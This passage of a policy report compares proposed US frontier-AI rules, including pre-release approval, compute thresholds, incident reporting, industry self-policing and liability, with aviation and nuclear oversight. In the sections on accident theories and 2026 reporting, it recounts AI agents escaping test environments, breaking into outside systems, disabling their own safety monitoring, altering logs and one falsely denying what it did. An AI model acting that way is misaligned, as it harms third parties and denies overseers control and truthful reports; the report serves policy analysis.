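The draft would also prohibit every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Anthropic has an interest in this clause, since the June directive halted access to two of its models until the end of that month. The reported wording appears to rule out another such halt unless a judge approves it.

In June, Anthropic also wrote that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, even though its blocking power is narrower than the framework's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July.

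Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The test is similar to Anthropic's, but the power belongs to the secretary and covers development as well as release. Nobody has introduced Anthropic's draft as a bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm's November summary, describes it as an early, private draft.

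The American AI Security Act is closer to aircraft certification because the review would come before each release. Gottheimer introduced it on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before first releasing it, and again after any substantial modification. The developer would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

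If the NSA missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from an understaffed or obstructive agency, but a backlog would also let dangerous models through. The 1938 drug law had a similar weakness, as it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. The FAA has no such deadline, and took more than eight years to approve the 787.

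The bill does not list loss of control among the dangers the NSA would look for, although the Hugging Face incident was a case of it. The House has referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Intelligence Committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it.

A third proposal came from the Senate, where the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September that their draft would create a "duty of care", requiring companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators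 weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators had not settled what "reasonable" would mean. Such a duty applies continuously and would not require a company to get a certificate before every release.

The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge those decisions in court. A company would then have to sue to release a blocked model, whereas under Anthropic's draft the government would have to sue to stop a release. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because delay hurts whichever side has to go to court. As a compromise, ARI suggests that an emergency order take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

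Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators disagreed over who should run the tests and had published no text by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the talks had stalled. Trump had already suggested that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

An older U.S. Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has the toughest penalty. It would ban anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting its requirements, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would run the testing programme.

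### The fullest design

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's type certification to AI and, unlike any of these bills, describes the whole process from a company's first plans to a model's withdrawal. It divides the process into five phases, and the developer would need approval from a new agency, the Federal AI Administration, to move from each phase to the next.

In the first phase, the developer discusses its plans informally with the agency and reports how much compute it expects to use. Only models expected to use more than 10²⁶ operations have to continue, though the agency can include a smaller model if its design is new enough. Most projects would go no further than this phase, which would keep the agency's workload down.

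The second phase ends with a training authorisation, without which the developer cannot start training. A board of agency officials and independent experts examines the application, which has to include:

- the model's design, its training data and how the developer plans to release it
- a training schedule, with the number of operations for each step
- predictions of how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error for each
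- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than predicted
- proof that the data centres can resist attackers who might try to steal the model

This gate has no close equivalent in aviation, where a manufacturer can build a prototype before the FAA has approved the design. *Certified Safe* justifies the gate by the risk that a model will be stolen. A trained model is in effect a computer file, and anyone who copies it gets the same capabilities as the company that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Approval just before release would come too late if a foreign government had already taken the file. The gate would also cover models that a company trains only for its own use.

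The predictions give the agency an early warning. During training, the developer saves and tests intermediate versions of the model. If a version performs outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its later predictions and may need stronger security. In an extreme case, such as a model that already matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training, the board could order a pause. Developers would have a reason to predict honestly, because predicting too high would mean paying for unnecessary safeguards and predicting too low would risk a delay.

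While the model trains, the agency and the developer also agree on how to judge it. The agency takes the lead in listing the requirements, which are known as the certification basis, as in aviation. The developer plans experiments to show that the model meets them. Most requirements would be the same for every model, with special conditions for new abilities. For example, if a model could browse the internet by itself, the agency could require it to follow the instructions that websites publish for automated visitors. Training usually takes several months, so doing this work during training should shorten the wait for approval.

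In the fourth phase, the developer runs the experiments and the agency checks the results against each requirement. If the model passes, the agency issues a document specifying how the developer may release it, since a model approved only for a company's own staff might not be suitable for the public. It also issues instructions for the fifth phase, after release, when the developer must maintain the required safety and security measures. The agency could recall the model if new dangers appeared, much as the FAA does with an airworthiness directive.

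The plan's author names five obstacles:

- **Unauthorised use.** A company could secretly use a model internally without approval, or release a different model from the one that the agency tested.
- **Incomplete requirements.** Nobody yet knows which requirements would together make a model safe to release. Very specific ones are easier to test but can miss a danger while appearing to guarantee safety.
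- **Unreliable experiments.** Each requirement needs a test that safe models pass and unsafe ones fail. Whether such tests are possible for AI is the most disputed technical question about approval.
- **The compute threshold.** The number of operations might not separate dangerous models from safe ones.
- **Cost and delay.** The process could slow American developers down or be too expensive for small companies.

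The second and third obstacles are much more serious for AI than for aviation. The FAA starts with detailed rules developed over decades, yet the Airbus A380, the largest passenger airliner, still needed 32 special conditions. An AI agency would have to write most of its first rules from scratch. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and making them more specific as the agency learns, but broad principles are harder to test against and leave more to officials' judgement.

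Its schedule also looks optimistic because it assumes that a developer releases a new generation of models every one or two years, which would leave time for all five phases. If companies released major updates every few months and each needed a new review, an agency would have a much heavier workload.

### The compute threshold

Any approval scheme needs a rule for which models require approval. Training compute is a convenient criterion because developers can estimate it before training begins and it is expensive enough to be hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that the amount needed falls about sixfold a year.

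At that rate, if a model needs 10²⁵ operations today, the compute needed for an equally capable model in *t* years is:

10²⁵ ÷ 6ᵗ

This gives about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, 2.8 × 10²³ after two and 4.6 × 10²² after three. A model that only just falls under Anthropic's framework today could be matched next year by one trained with a sixth of the threshold compute. The higher American threshold of 10²⁶ would last only about 15 months longer, because a sixfold annual improvement cuts the required compute tenfold in that time. If chip prices stayed the same, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $17 million in a year and less than $3 million in two.

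The sixfold figure is an average, and progress on a particular danger, such as designing pathogens, could be faster or slower. *Certified Safe* has an older example of the same trend. The best model of 2021, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion outperformed it. Training compute probably fell by less than the fortyfold reduction in parameters, because developers often train small models on more data.

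The simplest remedy is to change the threshold regularly. Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year, and ARI proposes that the regulator review it on a fixed cycle. At the estimated rate, however, the threshold could be six times too high after a year. The regulator would first have to decide what the threshold is for. It would have to cut the number sixfold each year to keep covering models with the same dangerous abilities, but raise it to cover only the few most advanced models, since the compute used in training grew more than fourfold a year between 2017 and 2024. If both trends continued for two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ would fall to 2.8 × 10²³ for the first purpose or rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ for the second.

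This weakens the argument that a regulator could examine every model because there are so few. If the threshold for approval rises with the frontier, the workload would stay small, but the rules would leave out cheaper models that are as dangerous as the ones approved two years earlier. Basing the threshold on how dangerous a model is would eventually bring in many more companies. Approval of frontier models might still be worthwhile, because although it could not keep a new ability under control indefinitely, it would delay its spread and give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare defences.

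Another remedy is to define the models by what they can do. A bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) would cover any model that performs very well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This definition is closer to the real concern, but a company may not know whether its model qualifies until it has trained and tested it. The definition would therefore work better for approving a release than for authorising training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would let the commerce secretary set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation. Regulations are quicker to change than a statute, but they give an official more control over which companies face the rules.

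Lawmakers can also regulate companies according to their size. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases its requirements on a developer's revenue and resources, including spending on security and evaluation as well as on training. A large developer could not escape such a rule by training its models more efficiently, but a small company could. Anthropic's framework has the same gap, because a company has to exceed both the compute threshold and one of the financial ones. Even if the agency cut the compute threshold sixfold every year, a start-up with a dangerous model would remain exempt until it earned more than $500 million a year or spent more than $1 billion on research.

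## The case for incident reporting and continuous oversight instead of approval

Regulators and investigators dealt with the Boeing 787's battery fires after certification had missed the danger. Some people who want AI regulation to borrow from aviation think this oversight after certification is the part worth copying. They would put less effort into deciding whether a model is safe to release, and more into watching how it behaves in use, reporting what goes wrong and checking how its developer operates.

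### Continuous assessment

*We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) made this argument in May, when the Trump administration was considering tests before release. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is the executive chairman of three technology companies, including Databricks, so he has a financial interest in the rules. He argues that an approval test would have to anticipate every harmful task someone might give a model, every tool it might use and every setting it might work in. No regulator could do this, because a customer can connect an approved model to a tool that did not exist when the regulator tested it.

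He proposes an "AI Safety Management System" instead. Airlines use the same term, although he does not mention aviation. Pre-release tests would serve only as a baseline, much as a driving test does. Independent assessors would then keep examining how the system behaves in the real world, and a developer's duties would grow with the system's impact and autonomy. Developers that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get a safe harbour from penalties.

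Stoica's comparison with people is weaker than his point about testing. Society does not lock people up for crimes they might commit, but a person, unlike an AI system, cannot make thousands of copies of himself overnight. He also wants regulation to cover only conduct that would be illegal for a human, which conflicts with the idea of a safety management system. The United crew's near miss in 1974 was worth reporting because it revealed a hazard, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. A regulator that looked only for illegal conduct would overlook many AI near misses.

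### Supervising the developer

Approval also requires someone to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, combine them and connect them to other software. A regulator could not approve every adjustment, but if it exempted the small ones it might miss a dangerous one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid the problem by regulating the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such a company might have to report regularly on new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also report whenever it made a major decision that could greatly increase capability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

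Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banking. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker does not normally do anything that makes it more dangerous. A bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps running its models after release while attackers look for ways around the safeguards. The nearest equivalent in aviation is the FAA's continuing oversight of airlines.

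Supervising the company could also catch dangers that tests of a single model would miss. A developer might let a foreign spy steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security. Two models could be dangerous only in combination, such as a highly capable agent without knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

A company might try to escape the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. They admit they have no good answer if dangerous abilities spread to companies below the threshold, but they recommend investing heavily in protecting infrastructure.

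Their proposal specifies whom to regulate but not how strictly. They consider options from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. A government could also combine supervision with approval, as the FAA does.

The draft Great American AI Act is an example of supervision without approval. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released it in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The auditor would check whether the company follows its framework and whether the framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion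 Draft)* from Trahan's office. Without the second check, a company could pass the audit by writing weak rules and following them.

The center could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. Developers would have to publish a risk assessment no later than the release of a new model, but they would not need permission to release it. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

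Obernolte and Trahan reworked these ideas into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in July. It limits the licensed assessments to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The assessor would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The assessments would also cover a company's internal use of its models. The bill is still changing. In November Trahan published an outline that would leave stricter state laws in force, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had not appeared.

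### Sharing reports and data

Audits examine one company at a time, but airlines also learn from each other's problems. Higgins proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with AI companies, regulators and academics as members. Every AI product would have a button for reporting false or unsafe answers, and each report would go to both the company and this new body. The body would also collect data from the AI systems and look for early signs of danger, as airlines do with flight data.

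Higgins thinks AI companies work on safety separately and mostly react to mistakes, as early aviation companies did. The button would work best for problems that users can see, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong dose of a medicine. If an agent broke into another organisation's computers while doing a task, its user might never know. The agent's log, which records each step it took, is a better equivalent of flight data, but logs can contain customers' private messages and the company's secrets.

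Companies may also worry that sharing information with competitors will break antitrust law. An existing law lets them share information about cyber threats without that risk, and the Great American AI Act would extend it until 2035. An incident in which a model deceived its developer might not qualify as a cyber threat, so a forum like the one Higgins describes might need its own antitrust protection.

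### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power companies went further than sharing data and agreed to inspect one another. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and had no detectable effect on health, but it damaged the whole industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

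INPO sets performance standards and sends teams to check whether plants meet them. The teams include INPO staff and experienced people from other plants, who know where operators tend to cut corners. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 4 (significant problems). It does not publish the results, but it shares lessons with other plants, usually without naming the plant they came from.

Congress gave INPO no power to punish anyone. Its influence came from the companies that founded it, which gave it "ample authority" to press individual members to change, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to a presentation on the CSIS website, INPO could go to a company's board if its plant did not fix its problems, and INPO's pressure could lead to a shutdown or the replacement of senior executives. Its ratings also affected what a plant paid for insurance. Some members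 resisted in the first five years, and the industry gave INPO more authority after a review by senior executives.

The nuclear advocate Jack Devanney thinks insurance is the main reason the industry's self-policing worked. The Price-Anderson Act requires all operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, so each company has a financial reason to worry about badly run plants in other states. Devanney adds that a plant outside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would find it almost impossible to get insurance. These pressures may explain why self-policing worked better than one would expect from goodwill alone, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also inspecting plants at the time, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

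In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a self-regulator for offshore drilling, modeled on the nuclear industry's (NEI Nuclear Notes, *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model*, 2011). The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, had said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

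AI developers share some of this interest, since one company's disaster could turn the public and Congress against all of them. But they do not have a common insurance pool, a body with the right to inspect them, or a federal regulator that licenses them. They also compete more directly than the electric utilities of 1979, most of which had a regional monopoly. An engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI would learn secrets that could help Google, so an AI version of INPO would probably need more inspectors of its own. Live Science warns that companies could use joint safety rules to protect themselves from new rivals. If the AI body copied INPO's secrecy, people outside the industry could not tell whether its inspectors were strict.

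### The Joint Commitment

The closest that AI companies have come to a scheme like INPO is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and prevent them from hacking other systems
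- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that Congress might later make these steps law. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, but the agreement creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

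The board committee resembles INPO's practice of taking problems to directors. The main difference is that nuclear companies all answered to the same inspectors, whereas each AI company chooses its own auditor, as Londono (2026) points out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The audits produce no common score, so nobody could use them to rank the companies or set insurance premiums. The four layers also do not require the companies to tell each other about incidents.

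Londono suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers, might be able to enforce the promises because the companies made them publicly. That might work if a company hired no auditor, but it would be much harder to show that a company had deceived anyone by hiring a lenient one.

### Two theories of accidents

Inspections and shared reports are useful only if organisations can learn to prevent accidents. Sociologists have disagreed about this since Three Mile Island.

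Normal accident theory, which Charles Perrow developed in *Normal Accidents* (1984), holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see at the time. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Neither problem would have been a disaster alone, but together they led the operators to think the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

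Perrow also warned that safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds parts that can interact. He wanted to abandon nuclear power but thought aviation was worth keeping and improving.

High reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had surprisingly few accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety ahead of output, and a culture in which people report their own mistakes. Even a junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck can stop a landing. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and airline safety management systems are based on the same belief that good organisation can keep a hazardous technology safe.

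In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of US nuclear weapons. He found a series of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better, even though no weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour high reliability theory. He also found that military organisations had often failed to learn from the near misses, because admitting a mistake would have embarrassed the people responsible.

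AI agents appear to have both of Perrow's properties. They work through many tools and other organisations' systems, sometimes in large groups, and act faster than a person can follow. Normal accident theory therefore predicts that even careful developers will keep having incidents from unexpected combinations of small failures. Its remedy is to simplify the system and slow it down, for example by cutting test computers off from the internet and limiting how many agents work together. High reliability theory predicts that well-run companies will have fewer incidents than badly run ones, and that incidents will become less frequent as companies share what they learn.

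The incidents of 2026 give some support to each. In the cases Anthropic found in its own tests, its models used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented its model from going online at all. A better-run test could avoid these ordinary mistakes. But ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In both cases, the safety system became part of the failure, much as Perrow warned.

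One of those agents then falsely denied what it had done, a problem that neither theory had to address in valves or aircraft. AI developers also replace their models every few months, while a carrier's crew can practise for years with the same equipment. Developers should be able to reuse what they learn about running tests, but what they learn about one model's behaviour may not apply to the next. Learning from incidents also works only if the early ones are survivable, and supporters of stricter control doubt that they will be.

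### What better reporting would have changed in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

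Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests is the best example of how reporting can help. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs. According to CFO Dive, it found that three Claude models had reached the internet from another company's testing environment and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later raised its count to four cases.

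Such incidents are easy to miss without a full search. If the first three had happened in one run each, someone who checked 1,000 of the 141,000 runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding any of them. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to check every run. A shared reporting system might have given Anthropic that reason sooner, since most of OpenAI's 19 cases came before the break-in at Hugging Face, though that depends on when OpenAI discovered them.

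A common format would make the reports easier to compare. Each report would need to state how many runs the company had searched, as Anthropic did, because a count of incidents means little without that total. If one company reports 19 cases and another four, the first may have more dangerous agents, or it may have run more of them or looked harder. Reports would also need to list the agent's tools and permissions, how long the incident went unnoticed and which safeguard failed, so that analysts could find causes that several companies share.

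The definition of an incident matters even more. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill introduced two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes anything that happens during structured testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began. It would probably also exclude the cases in Anthropic's review. The FRONTIER Act is broader. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the act's four kinds of "critical safety incident" do not require harm, so it would cover some near misses. One of the three is loss of control, which the act does not define.

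The FRONTIER Act would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident after it had good reason to believe that one had occurred. The report would go to the US Commerce Department, and the bill's reporting rules do not require the developer to tell the victim, so OpenAI could have met the deadline while the Australian government still did not know about the incident.

Immunity might encourage companies to report sooner, but none of these bills includes the protection that aviation gives to people who report. The FRONTIER Act would keep reports confidential, but state attorneys general could request them, and its reporting rules do not prevent anyone from using a report against the company that sent it. The Great American AI Act would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, but it would not give similar protection to developers that disclose incidents. It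 would protect employees from retaliation only when they report a violation of federal AI law, so an engineer who reported a near miss that broke no law might have no protection.

The FAA's protection excludes accidents and crimes, so an exact copy of it would not have covered the Medicare breach either. It would suit cases where an agent tried to get into a system and failed. Companies may now be hiding many of these failed attempts or not looking for them, and the government would lose little by giving up the right to punish companies for them. Immunity for successful break-ins is harder to justify, since the victims could lose their right to compensation.

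An independent investigator could have compared the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which models got out of test environments, and examined whether they had a common cause, such as a testing company that served more than one developer. It could also have criticised the government, as the NTSB can. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists auditors, incident reports and emergency orders, but no such investigator.

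Such an investigator would need reliable evidence. An airliner's flight data recorder keeps a record that the crew cannot rewrite, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face altered log files. Developers would have to store their agents' logs where the agents could not change them.

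## The case against treating AI as a high-risk industry

Approval and incident reporting both give the main duties to the company that develops a model. Critics of the comparison with aviation would instead focus regulation on the people and businesses that use the model. An airliner carries people and cargo between airports, so the FAA can list the ways it might fail. A general-purpose model has many uses, such as drafting a wedding speech, checking a bank's software or suggesting a drug dose, and the harm it might do depends on who uses it and where.

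If this argument is right, AI is the wrong kind of thing to compare with a high-risk industry, and milder rules would not fix that. The FAA decides how rare each failure must be by its effect on a flight. A wrong number from an AI model does no harm in a pub quiz but could kill a hospital patient, so nobody can decide how rare such errors must be without knowing what the model is used for.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) contrasts AI models with drugs. A drug's chemical properties are fixed, he argues, so its risks are limited and measurable. A model's behaviour varies across a nearly infinite range of inputs, and even its developers cannot stop it from making things up. Lyons concludes that a government certificate would provide "at most a false sense of security". This is a good reason not to promise too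 much in a certificate, but if developers cannot predict what their models will do, that is also a reason to worry about releasing them.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most developed version of the objection. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity and expects it to change society over decades, which would leave time to adapt.

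Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker's message tricks someone into giving up a password. The attacker might ask a model to collect details from social media profiles, pick out likely targets and write a friendly email. Each request could equally come from an honest marketing department. The steps become a crime only when the attacker's own software combines them, and the model has no access to that software. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They would put the main defences in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

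The argument works well for phishing, but it is weaker for an ability that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as guiding a beginner through making a pathogen. It also does not cover the Hugging Face break-in, where no user had bad intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. OpenAI's agents did fail in a test, but the test affected another company. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better cybersecurity would protect against rogue agents as well as human attackers.

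Some critics put AI models in the same category as speech. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, points out that the United States punishes fraud and defamation after publication but has long rejected requiring government approval before it. Even the narrow rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review has caused years of disputes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which lists FAA type certification as a possible template for licensing AI, also examines the risk of lawsuits under the First Amendment. The speech argument is much stronger for a model that answers political questions than for an agent that breaks into a computer. It is mainly an argument against requiring approval before release, since the government could still punish harm afterwards.

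### Regulating uses through existing agencies

Critics would instead let each regulator police AI in its own field. The FAA would decide whether AI may help to fly an aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration would assess AI that reads medical scans, and banking regulators would check AI that approves loans. Each agency already knows what a failure looks like in its industry and can punish the companies responsible. For everything else, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would let experiments proceed unless they pose a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses, according to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*.

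Aviation provides some support for this. Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators held AI in aircraft to existing safety standards instead of lowering them to encourage its use. They also cite self-driving cars, which several federal, state and local regulators oversaw with fairly light rules and the threat of revoking a licence. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence, and they think this was a large part of why it fell behind. Both examples involve transport, where it is usually clear which product caused an accident. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has gone worse, because its harms are much harder to trace.

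This approach would require AI experts in every agency. Kevin Frazier of the libertarian Cato Institute says in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) that fewer than 1 percent of people with AI doctorates go into government. If a dozen agencies compete for these experts, each may end up with too few to question a developer's claims.

The agencies would also have to work with old laws. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare relying on them to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They cite the government's use of export controls in June to cut off Anthropic's models. The controls worked quickly, but the government lifted them after private negotiations, so other companies learned little about the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency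 for technology.

Some dangers fall outside every agency's field. An AI agent that escapes from a developer's test environment, for example, would not be covered by the regulators of medical devices, banks or aircraft. A fault in one model could also affect hospitals, banks and airlines at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn of this, citing the computer worms that spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. They use the example to argue against leaving AI to a few companies, but it is also a reason for someone to examine a model that many products share.

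The general-purpose objection therefore counts against certifying a model as safe for every use. It has much less force against testing for a few specific abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, which is all that the American AI Security Act proposes. It also does not rule out requiring developers to take measures such as protecting their models from theft.

### Is liability enough?

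Courts would handle much of what the agencies miss. Thierer, quoted by the advocacy group Encode AI, calls this after-the-fact approach the "heart and soul" of how America governs computing. Lyons argues that lawsuits would reveal, case by case, which designs and uses of AI cause injury, and that industry standards would develop from the results. Companies would also have an incentive to be careful in advance. Lyons cites Anthropic, which restricted Mythos even though the law didn't require it.

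Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks but suspects that existing law is mostly adequate if the government enforces and adapts it. Hugging Face survived the attack on it, but the argument that existing law is adequate is harder to make for a disaster that the responsible company could not pay for.

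A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose that a developer has assets of $10 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. If *p* is the probability of the disaster, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets, then:

- Expected harm to society = *p* × *H* = 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion a year
- Expected cost to the company = *p* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*) = 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year

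Suppose that a safety measure would remove the risk at a cost of $300 million a year. Society would gain much more than the measure costs, but the company would spend $300 million to save $100 million. Even a perfectly fair and efficient court could not correct this, because the company would already be bankrupt. For harms below $10 billion, liability gives the company the right incentive if victims can prove their case.

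Compulsory insurance could help. If the developer had to carry $40 billion of cover, and the insurer priced the risk correctly, their combined expected loss from the disaster would be $500 million a year, so the $300 million safety measure would be worth buying. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, which would leave an insurer guessing at the premium.

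The largest developers have far more than $10 billion. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October opinion article in Common Dreams, cites a reported valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic. On paper, Anthropic could pay for the disaster in the example many times over, but much of its value depends on future sales of AI and could vanish after a catastrophe. The article also makes the more basic point that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to repair the harm with money afterwards, which is impossible after mass deaths.

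The law has gaps even for smaller harms. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published after the November elections, concedes that current law probably cannot deal with harm from agents that a company uses only internally, as in the Hugging Face case. An employer is normally liable when an employee injures someone in the course of work, but this rule does not cover AI agents. Cato suggests that Congress clarify the law so that developers bear the cost.

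Courts are also slow. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to harms including the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The case was still pending 18 months after the shooting, according to International Business Times' *DeSantis Criticizes OpenAI's Altman Over Comments Accepting 'Some Bad Things' From AI*. By then, developers had replaced their models several times.

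The example shows why liability is not enough for the catastrophes that approval is meant to prevent. If liability were enough for all harms, it would be an argument against all new regulation, including audits and incident reports. For ordinary harms, it is a serious alternative to approval, but victims would still need evidence of what the AI system did, and reporting and record-keeping rules would help them get it.

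### The cost to small firms

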